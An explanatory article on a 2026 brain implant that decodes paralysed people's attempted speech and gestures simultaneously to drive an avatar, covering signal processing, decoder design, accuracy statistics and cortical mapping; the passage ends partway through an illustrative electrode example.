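# A brain implant that decodes speech and gestures at the same time for people with paralysis

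## What the implant does and how brain signals become words and movements

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device. On 14 September 2026, Samantha Brosler, the neurosurgeon Edward Chang and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reported in *Nature Neuroscience* that a single implant on the surface of the brain can pick up a paralysed person's attempts to speak and gesture at the same time. Three people with paralysis of the vocal tract and body tried to say set phrases and make common gestures, such as a wave or a thumbs-up, either separately (isolated attempts) or together (concurrent attempts). Two of them controlled a full-body avatar on a screen in real time. Earlier BCIs had given people speech or movement but never both at once, according to *Neuroprosthesis for paralysis enables simultaneous speech and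 body language* (2026), a news release from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded the work.

### Paralysis with an intact cortex

Speaking and waving both depend on the sensorimotor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement and receives sensation from the body. For speech, nerve fibres run from there to the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, and pass the signal to the cranial nerves that move the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx. The fibres for the arms and legs also run through the brainstem, so a stroke there can take away speech and limb movement at once. *A high-performance neuroprosthesis for speech decoding and avatar control* (Metzger, Littlejohn and colleagues, 2023) describes a previously healthy woman who had such a stroke at 30, which paralysed all four limbs and left her unable to speak intelligibly. Amyotrophic lateral sclerosis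 (ALS), which progressively destroys the motor neurons that carry commands to the muscles, can bring a person to a similar state more slowly.

In both conditions, the brain often still forms the command, but the command fails on the way to the muscles. In *The speech neuroprosthesis*, a review from Chang's laboratory, Silva, Littlejohn and colleagues (2024) point out that the groups of cortical cells representing speech movements may remain intact in people who can no longer articulate a word. This is uncertain, especially in ALS, where some of the dying motor neurons are in the cortex itself. The ability to think can also survive. The woman in the 2023 trial scored 29 out of 30 on a standard test of mental function, losing a point only because she could not physically draw a figure.

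This is why BCI researchers ask people to make a real effort to speak or move, even though little or nothing happens. The effort engages the same cortex as before the injury. Metzger and colleagues found that the woman's cortex still had its map of the mouth more than 18 years after her stroke left her unable to speak. The electrodes that responded most when she tried to make speech sounds with the front of her tongue were largely the ones that responded when she tried to raise her tongue (a correlation of 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match).

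Attempting to speak differs from imagining speech, in which a person only pictures saying or hearing a word, and from the private monologue of ordinary thinking. NIH describes the 2026 device as translating participants' "thoughts", which is imprecise. Silva and colleagues object to press coverage that calls this work mind reading, because the devices respond to deliberate efforts to speak. A person whose stroke damaged the motor cortex itself, or whose injury affects language (aphasia), may not produce the signals the decoders need and so may not benefit. As of the 2024 review, nobody had tried to treat aphasia with such an implant.

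The usual aid for people with severe paralysis is an eye-tracker. A camera follows the user's gaze as they spell by looking at letters on a screen, and a synthetic voice reads out the text. NIH calls eye-tracking the current standard of care but says it is slow, allows little expression and can exhaust the user. Silva and colleagues report that assistive devices like these, including head-trackers, usually reach at most 15 words per minute, compared with 150 to 200 in conversation. The woman in the 2023 trial reached about 14 words per minute with a head-tracker. Metzger, Liu and colleagues (2022) report in *Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis in an individual* that a man in an earlier UCSF trial typed about 4 with his commercial device. These aids also depend on the user's remaining movement, so someone who loses control of the eyes or neck can no longer use a device that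 relies on it.

### From electrode to output

The implant in the 2026 study is an electrocorticography (ECoG) array, a thin sheet of electrodes that lies on the brain's surface. The woman's 2023 system, an earlier example from the same laboratory, had 253 disc-shaped electrodes over the left side of her brain. Each had a recording contact 1 mm across, and they were set 3 mm apart. A connector fixed to her skull carried the signals through a cable to a computer. The 2026 system was also wired.

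Each electrode picks up a small voltage that varies with the activity of the many neurons beneath it. That voltage contains a good deal besides the command to move a lip, so the computer cleans it in stages:

1. It subtracts the average of all the channels from each one, which removes interference common to the whole array.
2. It filters the signal to keep only the fluctuations between 70 and 150 cycles per second (hertz, Hz). This is the high-gamma band, and its strength rises and falls with the firing rate of the neurons under the electrode.
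3. It measures that strength 200 times a second.
4. It rescales each measurement against the electrode's own last 30 seconds, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A value of 2 then means "well above this electrode's recent level" wherever on the array it comes from.

The resulting numbers, called features, are the decoder's input. Laboratories define the high-gamma band slightly differently. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control for an Individual* and *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface in an individual*, both on ECoG implants in people with ALS, use 70 to 170 Hz. Decoders can also use slower fluctuations. In the 2022 trial, Metzger and colleagues found that fluctuations below about 17 Hz distinguished attempted words better than high gamma did, and that the two together worked best. The 2023 system used both.

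A decoder is a trained model that maps the features to an intended word, phrase or movement. To train her decoder, the woman saw a sentence on a screen, waited for a cue and silently tried to say it. She did this 9,506 times over about two weeks. Because her attempts were silent, there was no audio to show when she attempted each sound. Metzger and colleagues therefore used connectionist temporal classification, a training method from speech recognition that scores the network on producing the right sounds in the right order, whatever their exact timing. For example, the output still counts as "was" whether the "w" or the final "z" sound is drawn out.

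About eight times a second, the trained network estimated the probability that she was attempting each of 39 speech sounds, or nothing. A program then combined these estimates with a language model, a statistical model of which word sequences are likely in English, and searched for the best-fitting sentence using only words from a list of 1,024. That sentence appeared on the screen as text.

The last stage greatly reduces errors. When Metzger and colleagues scored the 2022 spelling system on its neural decoder alone, the median error was 35.1% of characters. Adding the word list and language models reduced it to 6.13%. Users benefit from the improvement regardless of its source, but the score without the language model is a better measure of how much information the electrodes capture.

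Gesture decoding is usually simpler. The decoder selects one gesture from a closed set, or fixed list, and an animation program plays the matching movement. In the 2026 study, a speech model and a gesture model processed the brain activity in parallel, according to Кузнецова–Фантони's *Мозговой имплантат помог воспроизвести речь и жесты парализованных людей* (2026), a Russian press account. Decoded speech appeared as text at the bottom of the screen, and the avatar performed the decoded gesture. Both models also had a rest class for when the user was attempting nothing. Without one, the gesture model would have to produce a gesture during every spoken phrase. False activations, which are outputs the user never attempted, are a real danger in a combined system because speech and movement signals partly overlap in the cortex, according to 央广网's *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势* (2026), a Chinese press account.

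### Arrays on the surface and arrays in the cortex

The main alternative to ECoG is the microelectrode array, a grid of fine needles that surgeons push into the cortex. The needles record single neurons or small clusters, so the signal is much more detailed, but each array covers only about 4 by 4 mm. ECoG electrodes each record the combined activity of many neurons, but a single sheet of them can cover most of the speech area and reach the hand area directly above it.

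That reach is an advantage for a device that has to follow both the mouth and the arms, and the UCSF group had used it before. In the 2022 trial, the participant spelled sentences by silently attempting to say code words, then tried to squeeze his right hand to signal that he had finished. The decoder distinguished the squeeze from the speech with 98.43% accuracy. However, he made the two attempts one after the other, which makes them easier to tell apart than simultaneous attempts.

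Both kinds of implant require surgeons to open the skull, which carries risks from anaesthesia and infection. Microelectrodes also injure tissue where they enter, and Silva and colleagues cite studies in which neurons died at the site and the signal declined over time. Because the signal drifts from day to day, decoders for these arrays have traditionally needed regular recalibration, although software can now do part of that without the user's help. ECoG does not pierce the cortex and its signal tends to be steadier, but scar tissue can form around the sheet. The review rates ECoG a strong candidate for clinical use. Its writers have a stake in that judgement because they built the ECoG systems, several hold or have applied for related patents, and Chang co-founded a company, Echo Neurotechnologies. They acknowledge that microelectrode arrays have also performed at a high level in decoding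 speech.

### Accuracy, chance and word error rate

When the decoder chooses from a fixed set of options, the natural score is accuracy, the share of attempts it gets right. Accuracy means little without the chance level, the score expected from guessing. In the 2022 trial, the decoder identified single attempts at 26 code words ("alpha", "bravo" and so on) with a median accuracy of 54.2%. That is about 14 times the chance level, which is 1 in 26, or 3.85%, when the words are equally frequent, but nearly half the answers were still wrong. With only two equally frequent options, chance would be 50%, so the same accuracy would be hardly better than guessing.

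Attempting a phrase and a gesture at the same time lowers the chance level further if the decoder has to get both right. If there were 10 phrases and 5 gestures, for example, a random guess would get both right one time in 50. NIH does not give the number of phrases or gestures in the 2026 study, so readers can't calculate its chance level from the release alone.

For free sentences, researchers borrow a measure from speech recognition:

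word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words intended

The top line is the smallest number of word changes needed to turn the decoded sentence into the intended one. In one trial from 2023, the woman tried to say "How is your cold" and the decoder produced "Your old". Two words are missing ("how" and "is") and one is wrong ("old" for "cold"), which makes three errors in four intended words, a rate of 75%. Extra words also count as errors, so the rate can go above 100%.

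The measure gives every word equal weight. Another sentence from that trial, "Did you know him very well", lost its "very" and scored 17%, though its meaning barely changed. "What do you get if you finish" was decoded with "why" in place of "what", which made it a different question, but it scored 14%. Scores for single short sentences also vary widely, so Metzger and colleagues pooled the errors over blocks of about ten sentences before calculating the rate. Silva and colleagues give 5% as the standard for professional transcription and 25% as the upper limit of what speech-recognition engineers consider acceptable.

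Chance performance is harder to estimate for sentences, because a language model given noise still produces plausible English. Metzger and colleagues estimated it by scrambling the brain recordings in time and running them through the same system. The system performed far better on the real recordings, so the words were not coming from the language model alone.

Decoders can be tested offline or in real time. In an offline test, researchers decode recorded data, so they can compare many models on the same recordings without putting anyone through failed attempts. In a real-time test, the decoder runs while the user watches the result, so the software has to keep pace, and the user sees its mistakes and may react to them. The 2026 avatar test ran in real time.

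Papers often report offline and real-time results close together, and the numbers are easy to mix up. The lowest text error rate in the 2023 paper, a median of 4.92%, comes from an offline test on 50 fixed phrases. The real-time error rate is 25.5%, for sentences the woman had not attempted during training, drawn from a 1,024-word vocabulary. Metzger and colleagues also report 27.6% with a vocabulary of 39,378 words, again offline. For that test they reused the recordings and the trained network from the real-time sessions, expanded the list of words the system could output and retrained the language model to include the new words. The larger vocabulary raised the error rate only slightly, but the test did not measure how well the system would decode the rarer words, because she never tried to say them.

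## The real-time test with a full-body avatar

In the avatar test, two people with paralysis attempted phrases and gestures from fixed lists while a computer decoded their brain activity and showed the result on a screen. The decoders were 100% accurate on both speech and gestures for one participant, and 75% accurate on speech and 85% on gestures for the other. Both results are far above guessing, but because the lists were short and only two people took part, the error rates in everyday use remain very uncertain.

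### The participants and the implant

Three people took part in the study as a whole. Гайдамашко (2026), in *Пацієнт із паралічем зміг одночасно говорити й жестикулювати*, a Ukrainian press account that draws on the Colombian newspaper *El Espectador*, identifies them by study code. Bravo-1r is a man paralysed by a stroke at the age of 20, Bravo-3 is a woman who also had a stroke, and Bravo-6 is a man with ALS. According to NIH, the severity of their paralysis varied, both in the vocal tract and in the rest of the body.

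ALS can damage the cortex itself, so a good result in the man with ALS would be stronger evidence that the method can work across both conditions. But the press coverage does not identify which two of the three participants used the avatar, or which of those two got the perfect score.

Surgeons placed 253 electrodes on the surface of each participant's left sensorimotor cortex. The implant that Metzger and colleagues described in 2023 had the same number of electrodes on the same side. The left half of the brain mainly controls the right side of the body, so an implant there is well placed to record an attempted wave of the right hand. Nodding and shrugging use muscles on both sides of the body.

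The team first checked whether one array could pick up signals for both speech and gestures. Vazquez (2026), in *Crean un implante cerebral que permite a personas con parálisis comunicar palabras*, reports that the array recorded activity related to movements of the arms, mouth and face, such as shrugging, raising a fist and nodding. The researchers then connected two of the participants to the avatar.

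### What the participants had to do

The test had three tasks. In the first, a participant tried to make a particular gesture. In another, they tried to answer a conversational prompt aloud. In the combined task, they attempted both at once, for example trying to say a phrase while trying to wave. Гайдамашко reports lists of 10 phrases and 10 gestures.

The tasks with only one kind of attempt are a necessary control. If a decoder learned that every attempted greeting comes with a wave, it could score well on the combined task by detecting only the greeting and adding the wave automatically. That shortcut would produce visible errors when a participant attempts only speech or only a gesture.

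To score the test, the researchers also have to know what the participant meant. This is easy when the instruction is to give a thumbs-up, but harder when the prompt is a question such as "How are you?", which has several reasonable answers. Either the researchers have to fix the answer in advance or the participant has to confirm it by some other means, such as an eye-tracker. The coverage does not specify which method the team used. In both cases the computer or the researcher starts the exchange, so accuracy does not measure how the system performs when the user starts a conversation, interrupts someone or changes their mind halfway through a phrase.

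Press accounts differ slightly on what Bravo-6, the man with ALS, did. NIH says participants attempted phrases and gestures. Гайдамашко writes that Bravo-6 only imagined the gestures, without moving his body, and that the software still identified them. This may be loose wording for an attempt that produced no movement. If he did only imagine them, the result would suggest that the decoder can work without physical effort, which could help people who tire quickly. It would also make his data harder to compare with data from the other two participants.

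### From one recording to two outputs

The speech decoder and the gesture decoder work from the same stream of brain activity. Both are convolutional recurrent neural networks, according to Кузнецова–Фантони, who covered the study for the Russian science site N+1. Her account does not describe their layers or settings, but networks of this type generally work as follows:

1. The input is a table of numbers with one row per electrode and one column per moment in time.
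2. A convolutional layer slides a small filter along the time axis. At each position it multiplies the numbers under the filter by a set of learned weights and adds them up. The sum is large wherever a particular short pattern occurs, such as a burst of activity at one group of electrodes followed by a burst at another. Because the same filter runs over every moment, it can find the pattern whether the user starts early or late.
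3. A recurrent layer combines the filter outputs over time. At each step it computes a new summary from the previous summary and the latest filter outputs: h(t) = f(h(t−1), c(t)), where h is the summary, c is the set of filter outputs and f is a function learned in training. This lets the network use order. A phrase lasts much longer than one short burst, and two phrases may share sounds but arrange them differently.
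4. A final layer gives each option a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The gesture decoder's last step might assign probabilities of 0.70 to a wave, 0.15 to a thumbs-up, 0.10 to rest and 0.05 to everything else. The simplest rule is to select the most probable option, here the wave. Designers can also set a minimum probability, so that the avatar stays still unless a gesture reaches it. A high minimum prevents some false activations but causes the system to miss more real attempts.

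With a rest class in each decoder, the same system can handle speech alone, gestures alone and the two together:

| Speech decoder | Gesture decoder | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | Rest | No new text, no gesture |
| Phrase | Rest | Text only |
| Rest | Gesture | Gesture only |
| Phrase | Gesture | Text and gesture |

A single decoder could instead have a separate option for every combination of phrase and gesture. With 10 phrases, 10 gestures and a rest option for each, it would need 11 × 11 = 121 options, and the participant would have to supply training examples for all of them. Two parallel decoders need only 11 options each, but each has to recognise its own signal while the other kind of attempt changes the activity at some of the same electrodes. 央广网 reports that training on both kinds of attempt together improved performance and reduced errors.

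Participants chose the avatar's face, clothes and surroundings. Гайдамашко writes that words and movements come out within a few seconds, so "real time" here includes a short delay after the attempt.

The system seems to have shown decoded speech as text. Кузнецова–Фантони specifically describes text, and Гайдамашко also refers to text on the screen. The accuracy figures for speech are therefore best read as the share of attempts for which the system showed the right phrase, not as a measure of how well a listener could understand a synthetic voice. Some coverage gives the impression that the avatar talks. 央广网 says that a participant communicated by "voice" and gesture, but "voice" may be a product of translation, because the sentence closely resembles the caption of NIH's photograph, which refers to "speech and gesture communication".

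The other person in the conversation has to read text at the bottom of the screen while also watching the avatar's body. Text also lacks intonation, so the gesture has to convey more of the speaker's attitude. It is not clear from the coverage how closely the text and the gesture coincided. If the phrase appeared two seconds after a nod, the other person could take the nod as a response to something else.

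The gestures are also less flexible than the avatar's appearance might suggest. Much of the realism in what NIH describes as a "lifelike" result comes from the animation. A correct decision shows that the implant captured which gesture the participant attempted, not that the participant could make the wave bigger, slow it down or stop it in the middle.

### The accuracy figures

Кузнецова–Фантони gives the results for both avatar users:

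| | Gestures | Speech |
|---|---|---|
| One participant | 85% | 75% |
| The other participant | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores summarise three blocks of conversation, but accounts differ on how. 央广网 gives 100% as the median accuracy, while Vazquez calls it the average. An average of 100% would require every answer in all three blocks to be right, whereas a median of 100% requires only two perfect blocks, because the median is the middle value. Block scores of 100%, 100% and 70%, for example, have a median of 100% and an average of 90%.

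The median is the more likely reading because it is the more specific term and Chang's laboratory reported medians in its 2022 and 2023 papers. It applies separately to speech and gestures. If each was perfect in two of the three blocks, at least one block had no mistakes of either kind. The reported figures would also fit three such blocks.

It is unclear from the coverage whether the other participant's 85% and 75% are medians, averages or shares of all attempts. Гайдамашко mentions only this participant's 75%, next to the other's 100%, and omits the better gesture result of 85%.

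The separate figures do not directly give the chance that a combined message is entirely right. As an illustration, assume that the 85% and 75% both apply to combined attempts and that errors in speech and gesture occur independently. Multiplying the two gives 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64, so both outputs would be right about 64% of the time. The other 36% would divide up like this:

- in about 21% of attempts, the gesture would be right and the phrase wrong;
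- in about 11%, the phrase would be right and the gesture wrong;
- in about 4%, both would be wrong.

Errors may well not be independent. A lapse of attention or a burst of electrical noise could spoil both outputs at once, leaving more of the other attempts fully correct. Both outputs would be right 75% of the time if every gesture error coincided with a speech error, and 100 − 15 − 25 = 60% of the time if the errors never coincided. The true figure lies between these limits as long as both scores come from the same combined attempts. If they also include easier attempts at speech or gesture alone, the figure for combined messages could be lower than 60%.

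The kind of error matters too. If a speech-only system produces the wrong phrase, the listener may notice that it doesn't fit the conversation. In a combined system, an avatar could nod while the text reads "no", and the listener would see the conflict but not know which output to believe. But a correct gesture can also help the listener spot a wrong phrase. Which effect is larger depends on the phrases and gestures involved, and an accuracy percentage doesn't measure it.

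### What a few trials can show

The press accounts do not give the number of attempts behind each percentage. If each score came from 20 attempts, for example, the participant with the lower scores would have got 17 gestures and 15 phrases right, and one more error would have lowered either score by five percentage points. The real numbers of attempts may be larger.

Twenty attempts would be enough to rule out guessing. With 10 equally likely phrases, the probability of guessing at least 15 out of 20 correctly is about 1 in 100 billion. Even if the conversation used only four of the phrases, so that a guess was right 25% of the time, the probability would be about 4 in a million. The brain recordings must therefore have contained information about what the participant was trying to say.

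Estimating how reliable the system is takes much more data. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a result reasonably well under a standard calculation. For 15 correct out of 20, it runs from about 51% to 91%, and for 17 out of 20, from about 62% to 97%. The ranges overlap so much that the two-attempt difference between speech and gestures could easily be luck.

A perfect score has the same problem, although it looks more conclusive. If the true error rate is e, the probability of n correct attempts in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set this probability to 5% and solve for e:

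e = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 20, e is 0.139. A system that fails on nearly 14% of attempts would therefore still produce 20 correct answers in a row about one time in twenty. The limit falls slowly as the number of attempts grows:

| Attempts, all correct | Highest error rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

Someone who uses the system for 100 phrases a day would get about 14 wrong phrases at a 14% error rate, compared with about one at a 1% rate.

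These calculations also assume that attempts are independent, but attempts in one session share the same fatigue level, electrode state and recently trained decoder. Twenty attempts in one afternoon therefore provide less information than twenty spread over several weeks. Reporting blocks separately helps a little because it can show whether performance changed between them, but three blocks are too few to show a trend.

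More attempts by the same two people would not show how well the system would work for anyone else. Suppose we count both avatar users as successes and treat them as a random sample of people with similar paralysis. By the same reasoning as before, two successes out of two are still compatible with a system that works in only 22% of such people, because 0.22 × 0.22 is about 5%. The participants were not a random sample, because they had agreed to brain surgery and a demanding research programme, and the team had to judge them suitable. The gap between 75% and 100% on speech also suggests that results may differ a good deal from one user to the next, although we would need to know the number of attempts to be sure.

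False activations, in which a decoder produces speech when the user isn't trying to speak or a gesture when the user isn't trying to gesture, should be counted separately from other errors. They cannot occur in trials that prompt the participant to do both. They can occur in speech-only and gesture-only trials, and the risk is greatest during the long stretches of the day when a user is listening, thinking or watching television. Suppose the gesture decoder makes one decision every five seconds and wrongly produces a gesture in 1% of them. It would make 720 decisions in an hour, so the avatar would make about seven unwanted gestures if the user attempted none. The same decoder could still score 100% when the user is prompted to act. According to the coverage, both decoders can recognise rest, but it doesn't include how often they fail to.

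### The comparison with earlier work

Кузнецова–Фантони says that the team improved accuracy, and compares the new scores with 74.4% in "previous work". The article does not describe the task behind the 74.4%, so the percentages cannot be compared. If the tasks were comparable, the participant who scored 75% on speech would show an improvement of 0.6 percentage points, far too small to be meaningful in a test of this size, and the participant who scored 100% would show a large improvement.

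The earlier implant the article describes, in a paralysed man, decoded speech but not gestures. If the 74.4% comes from that line of work, the 2026 test could differ in at least three ways. Its participants sometimes had to do two things at once, which makes the task harder, but they chose from a short list, which makes it easier. Scoring may also have changed from words to whole phrases.

The same performance can produce very different percentages depending on whether accuracy is measured per word or per sentence. A decoder that gets each word right 94% of the time, independently, gets a whole five-word sentence right only about 73% of the time (0.94 to the fifth power). With a closed set of ten phrases, the decoder only has to tell one phrase from the other nine, and it can do so without getting every word right. A distinctive beginning or a difference in length may be enough.

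A fair comparison would use the same participants, lists and scoring, and change only the decoder or the kind of attempt. The team's test of different training data comes closer to this and is better evidence of progress than the 74.4%.

### What the closed sets leave out

With 10 phrases and 10 gestures, a user can produce 120 visible outputs, made up of 10 phrases in text alone, 10 gestures alone and 100 combinations. That is enough for greetings, simple answers and reactions. A user can say where it hurts or tell a joke only if the right phrase is already on the list.

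In the 2026 test, the decoder had to pick one of 100 combinations of phrase and gesture. The 2023 system chose each word from 1,024, and the user could combine words into sentences that nobody had put into the system beforehand, but the system got about a quarter of the words wrong. The 2026 test achieved higher accuracy in one participant, but on a much narrower problem.

If the user attempts a phrase outside the closed set, the decoder can only show one of the ten phrases or treat the attempt as rest. Showing a wrong phrase could be worse than showing nothing, because the output is always a fluent sentence that the listener has no reason to doubt. In an open system, a badly decoded sentence often looks garbled, so the listener can at least tell that something went wrong.

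Longer lists of phrases and gestures would make decoding harder, because new items would resemble existing ones more closely. A thumbs-up, for example, is easier to distinguish from a shrug than from a raised fist. The number of combinations would also grow faster than the lists. Fifty phrases and 20 gestures make 1,000 pairs, and nobody with severe paralysis could practise each pair many times. Parallel decoders would make that practice unnecessary if they could recognise a familiar phrase and a familiar gesture in a pairing the user had never practised. A good test would leave some pairs out of training and compare accuracy on those pairs with accuracy on the rest. The press accounts don't report whether the team did this.

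In a statement that Vazquez quotes, Chang says the technology needs tests with more participants and larger sets of words and gestures before it can be widely used. Гайдамашко describes the trial as a first phase and reports that the team is now working on a larger vocabulary and more gestures. Debara Tucci, who directs the NIH institute that published the news release, calls the results promising, but her assessment is not independent because NIH funded the research.

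The wired connection is adequate for testing whether two decoders can run on one implant, but it also limits where people can use the system. The team plans to test a wireless version. The conversation in these tests followed prompts on a schedule set by the researchers. In an ordinary conversation, the user would have to decide when to speak, the decoders would have to ignore brain activity between attempts, and the other person would not know the list of possible answers.

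## Brain recordings of speech, gestures and both together

The two decoders in the avatar test share one set of electrodes. The recordings must therefore contain separable signals for speech and gestures that stay recognisable when the user attempts both at once. Recordings from several laboratories show that the signals overlap but can be told apart. Attempting both at once changes the signals, but in the 2026 study, decoders handled concurrent attempts better after training on such attempts.

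### The map of the body on the cortex

In the 1930s the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and colleagues applied small electric currents to the motor cortex of patients and noted which part of the body moved. Their results became the textbook map known as the homunculus (Latin for "little man"), which lays out the body in order along the cortex, with the feet near the top of the head, the hand further down and the mouth lower still. The original results were less tidy. Gordon, Chauvin and colleagues (2023) point out in *A somato-cognitive action network alternates with effector regions in motor cortex* that only about half of the sites produced any movement, mostly of the foot, hand or mouth, and that the areas for different body parts overlapped substantially.

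A combined speech and gesture system would be easy to build if the textbook map were exact. Engineers could connect the electrodes over the mouth area to the speech decoder and those over the hand area to the gesture decoder, and neither decoder would pick up the other's signal.

Gordon and colleagues re-examined the map with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. They scanned seven adults at rest for about 3 to 30 hours each, at a resolution of 2.4 mm. Activity in regions of the same network tends to rise and fall together, even at rest. The foot, hand and mouth areas were each linked mainly to the matching area on the other side of the brain and to the neighbouring sensory cortex. Three further regions lay between them and were strongly linked to each other and to a network that helps start and control actions.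 All seven adults had these "inter-effector" regions (an effector is a body part that carries out a movement). The regions also appeared in averages from much larger datasets, including one of 4,000 people from UK Biobank.

Two of the participants then made 25 different movements in the scanner. Finger movements activated the centre of the hand area, while wrist, elbow and shoulder movements activated rings around it. Moving the shoulder therefore produced two peaks, one above the finger area and one below. A shrug is harder to separate from speech than a finger movement because its lower peak is closer to the mouth area.

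The inter-effector regions responded to many kinds of movement, including tightening the abdomen. In a task that separated planning a hand or foot movement from carrying it out, these regions were more active during planning, while the foot, hand and mouth areas were not. A sheet of electrodes stretching from the mouth area to the hand area also covers the inter-effector region between them. Electrodes there would probably help a decoder detect that the user is about to act, but give it little information about which action.

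The classical map still broadly holds. *Moving in on human motor cortex*, another mapping study, found that individual body parts have fairly distinct response profiles in the primary motor and sensory cortex, and that neighbouring body parts tend to group together. It also found some odd groupings, such as the abdomen with the lips, jaw and tongue.

### Speech-related neurons in the hand area

Each point in an fMRI image averages over a very large number of neurons, so fMRI can't show whether a single neuron responds to more than one part of the body, but microelectrodes can. In *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech*, Stavisky, Willett and colleagues (2019) recorded from two people, T5 and T8, who had tetraplegia (paralysis affecting all four limbs) from spinal-cord injuries but could still speak. Each had two 96-electrode arrays in the "hand knob", a part of the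 motor cortex that responds strongly when they attempt to move the arm or hand.

In each trial the participant heard one of 10 syllables or 10 short words, waited for a cue and repeated it aloud. On the textbook map, speaking should have had little effect in the hand knob, but it changed the activity of about half the neurons or more. The researchers also trained a classifier to identify the sound from a single attempt:

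| | T5 | T8 |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes that responded to speaking | 73 of 104 | 47 of 101 |
| Single neurons that responded to speaking | 13 of 22 | 12 of 25 |
| Accuracy for syllables | 84.6% | 54.7% |
| Accuracy for words | 83.5% | 61.5% |

Chance was between 8.6% and 10.1% in these tests, so even T8's weaker signals carried a good deal of information about speech.

Several results suggest that the activity came from speaking rather than from hearing the prompt. Neural activity changed two to nearly seven times as much after the cue to speak as after the prompt. A classifier that used only the half-second after the prompt scored 11.1% to 16.6%, barely above chance. Of the 120 electrodes that responded to syllables, 99 also responded when the participants moved their lips, tongue or jaw without speaking.

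Attempted arm movements changed activity in the hand area about 2.8 times as much as speaking and mouth movements did. A gesture decoder with a high enough threshold could filter out much of the speech signal, but a gesture could easily mask speech at the same electrodes.

These results don't necessarily contradict Penfield. Electrical stimulation shows where a current can make a body part move, whereas a recording shows where activity changes during a movement. Neurons in the hand area may change their firing during speech without helping to move the tongue. Stavisky and colleagues also warn that long-term paralysis may have altered their participants' brains. Speech signals might have become stronger in an area that had lost its usual role. That would limit how far the findings apply to healthy brains, but it matters less for BCIs, because their users are paralysed too.

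The recordings also suggest how false activations could arise. When T5 began to speak, the largest component of the neural activity was almost identical for every word, with 98.7% of its variation shared across words, compared with 87.3% in T8. Researchers had already found a similar general "start" signal in monkeys reaching with an arm. If speech and gestures produce similar start signals at the same electrodes, a gesture decoder trained only on gestures and rest could learn to detect the start of any action and so produce a gesture when the user begins to speak.

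Willett, Deo and colleagues (2020), in *Hand Knob Area of Premotor Cortex Represents the Whole Body Compositionally*, recorded from the same area in people with tetraplegia and found strong responses to attempted movements of the face, head, arms and legs. The activity had one component for the limb and another for the type of movement, so equivalent movements of different limbs, such as grasping with the hand and curling the toes, produced partly similar patterns. A decoder that relied on the movement component alone would confuse these movements.

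The overlap also appears outside the hand area. UC Davis reports that a man whose speech implant had no electrodes in that area could use the same system to move a computer cursor.

### One implant for mouth and upper-body movements

An implant can therefore pick up both speech and gestures either by covering both the mouth area and the hand area or by using the mixed signals within each. The UCSF array is large enough to do both, which helps explain why the 2026 team could record mouth movements, shrugs and nods with it. An earlier UCSF participant had already used his implant to produce words and to move a robotic arm, according to UCSF Health's *First “Neuroprosthesis” Expands Vocabulary and Mobility for Man With Paralysis*.

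An implant on the left side may also be enough for gestures with either hand. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* describes two people with spinal-cord injuries in the neck who attempted 48 different hand gestures while microelectrodes recorded from the left side of the brain. A classifier identified about 70% of attempts correctly, compared with about 2% by chance, and about 90% when there were only 10 gestures. The recordings show that one hemisphere contains information about gestures with both hands, but accuracy with microelectrodes doesn't predict accuracy with a surface array.

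NIH and the press accounts don't report how many of the 253 electrodes in the 2026 study responded to both speech and gestures. That number would help explain the results, because the two decoders could work more independently if fewer electrodes responded to both.

### A simple model of two attempts at once

The simplest assumption about a concurrent attempt is that the activity for speech and the activity for the gesture add up at each electrode:

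activity = baseline + speech part + gesture part

The baseline is the activity at rest. The speech part is the change when the user attempts a phrase alone, and the gesture part is the change when the user attempts a gesture alone.

*Linear summation of outputs in a balanced network model of motor cortex* offers a theoretical reason to expect something like this. It argues that if the outputs of different points in the motor cortex add up, the result of activating several together is easy to predict, which may make it simpler for the brain to generate commands. Such addition would also help engineers, because a user could practise each phrase and each gesture alone, and the engineers could calculate what every combination should look like.

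Real activity may depart from the sum, so the full model needs another term:

activity = baseline + speech part + gesture part + interaction

The interaction is whatever remains after adding the other three terms. Researchers can estimate it by recording four conditions:

interaction = concurrent − speech alone − gesture alone + rest

They add rest back because the speech-alone and gesture-alone recordings each include the baseline, so subtracting both removes it twice. An interaction of zero means the two parts add. A negative value means the electrode was less active than the sum predicts, and a positive value means it was more active.

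Measuring an interaction takes more data than comparing two conditions because the estimate combines the noise of four averages instead of two. If all conditions are equally noisy, researchers need twice as many attempts per condition to measure the interaction with the same precision.

The choice of units can also make independent groups of neurons appear to interact. Suppose two such groups lie under one electrode, and the speech group produces fluctuations with an amplitude of 3 while the gesture group produces fluctuations with an amplitude of 4. When independent fluctuations mix, their power (the square of the amplitude) adds, so the combined amplitude is √(9 + 16) = 5. A researcher who added the amplitudes would expect 7 and wrongly conclude that the two signals suppress each other.

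Rescaling can have a similar effect. The 2023 UCSF system rescaled each measurement against the electrode's previous 30 seconds of activity. During a run of concurrent attempts, those 30 seconds would contain more activity than usual, so the signal from each new attempt would look smaller than it was. If the 2026 team used the same procedure, a fair test of the additive model would have to correct for this or randomize the order of the different kinds of attempt.

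### An example with two electrodes

An invented example shows how an interaction can mislead a decoder. Electrode A is near the hand area and electrode B is near the mouth area. The user can say "hello", wave or give a thumbs-up, and the average activity for each attempt is as follows:

| Attempt | Electrode A | Electrode B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| "Hello" alone | 2 | 5 |
| Wave alone | 6 | 2 |
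| Thumbs-up alone | 4 | 2 |

A simple gesture decoder could store only the average readings for nothing, a wave and a thumbs-up, and match each new reading to the closest average. Distance here is the sum of the squared differences at the two electrodes. When the user says "hello" without gesturing, the reading is (2, 5), which is 17 from nothing, 25 from a wave and 13 from a thumbs-up. The decoder therefore selects thumbs-up, and the avatar makes a gesture the user did not attempt.

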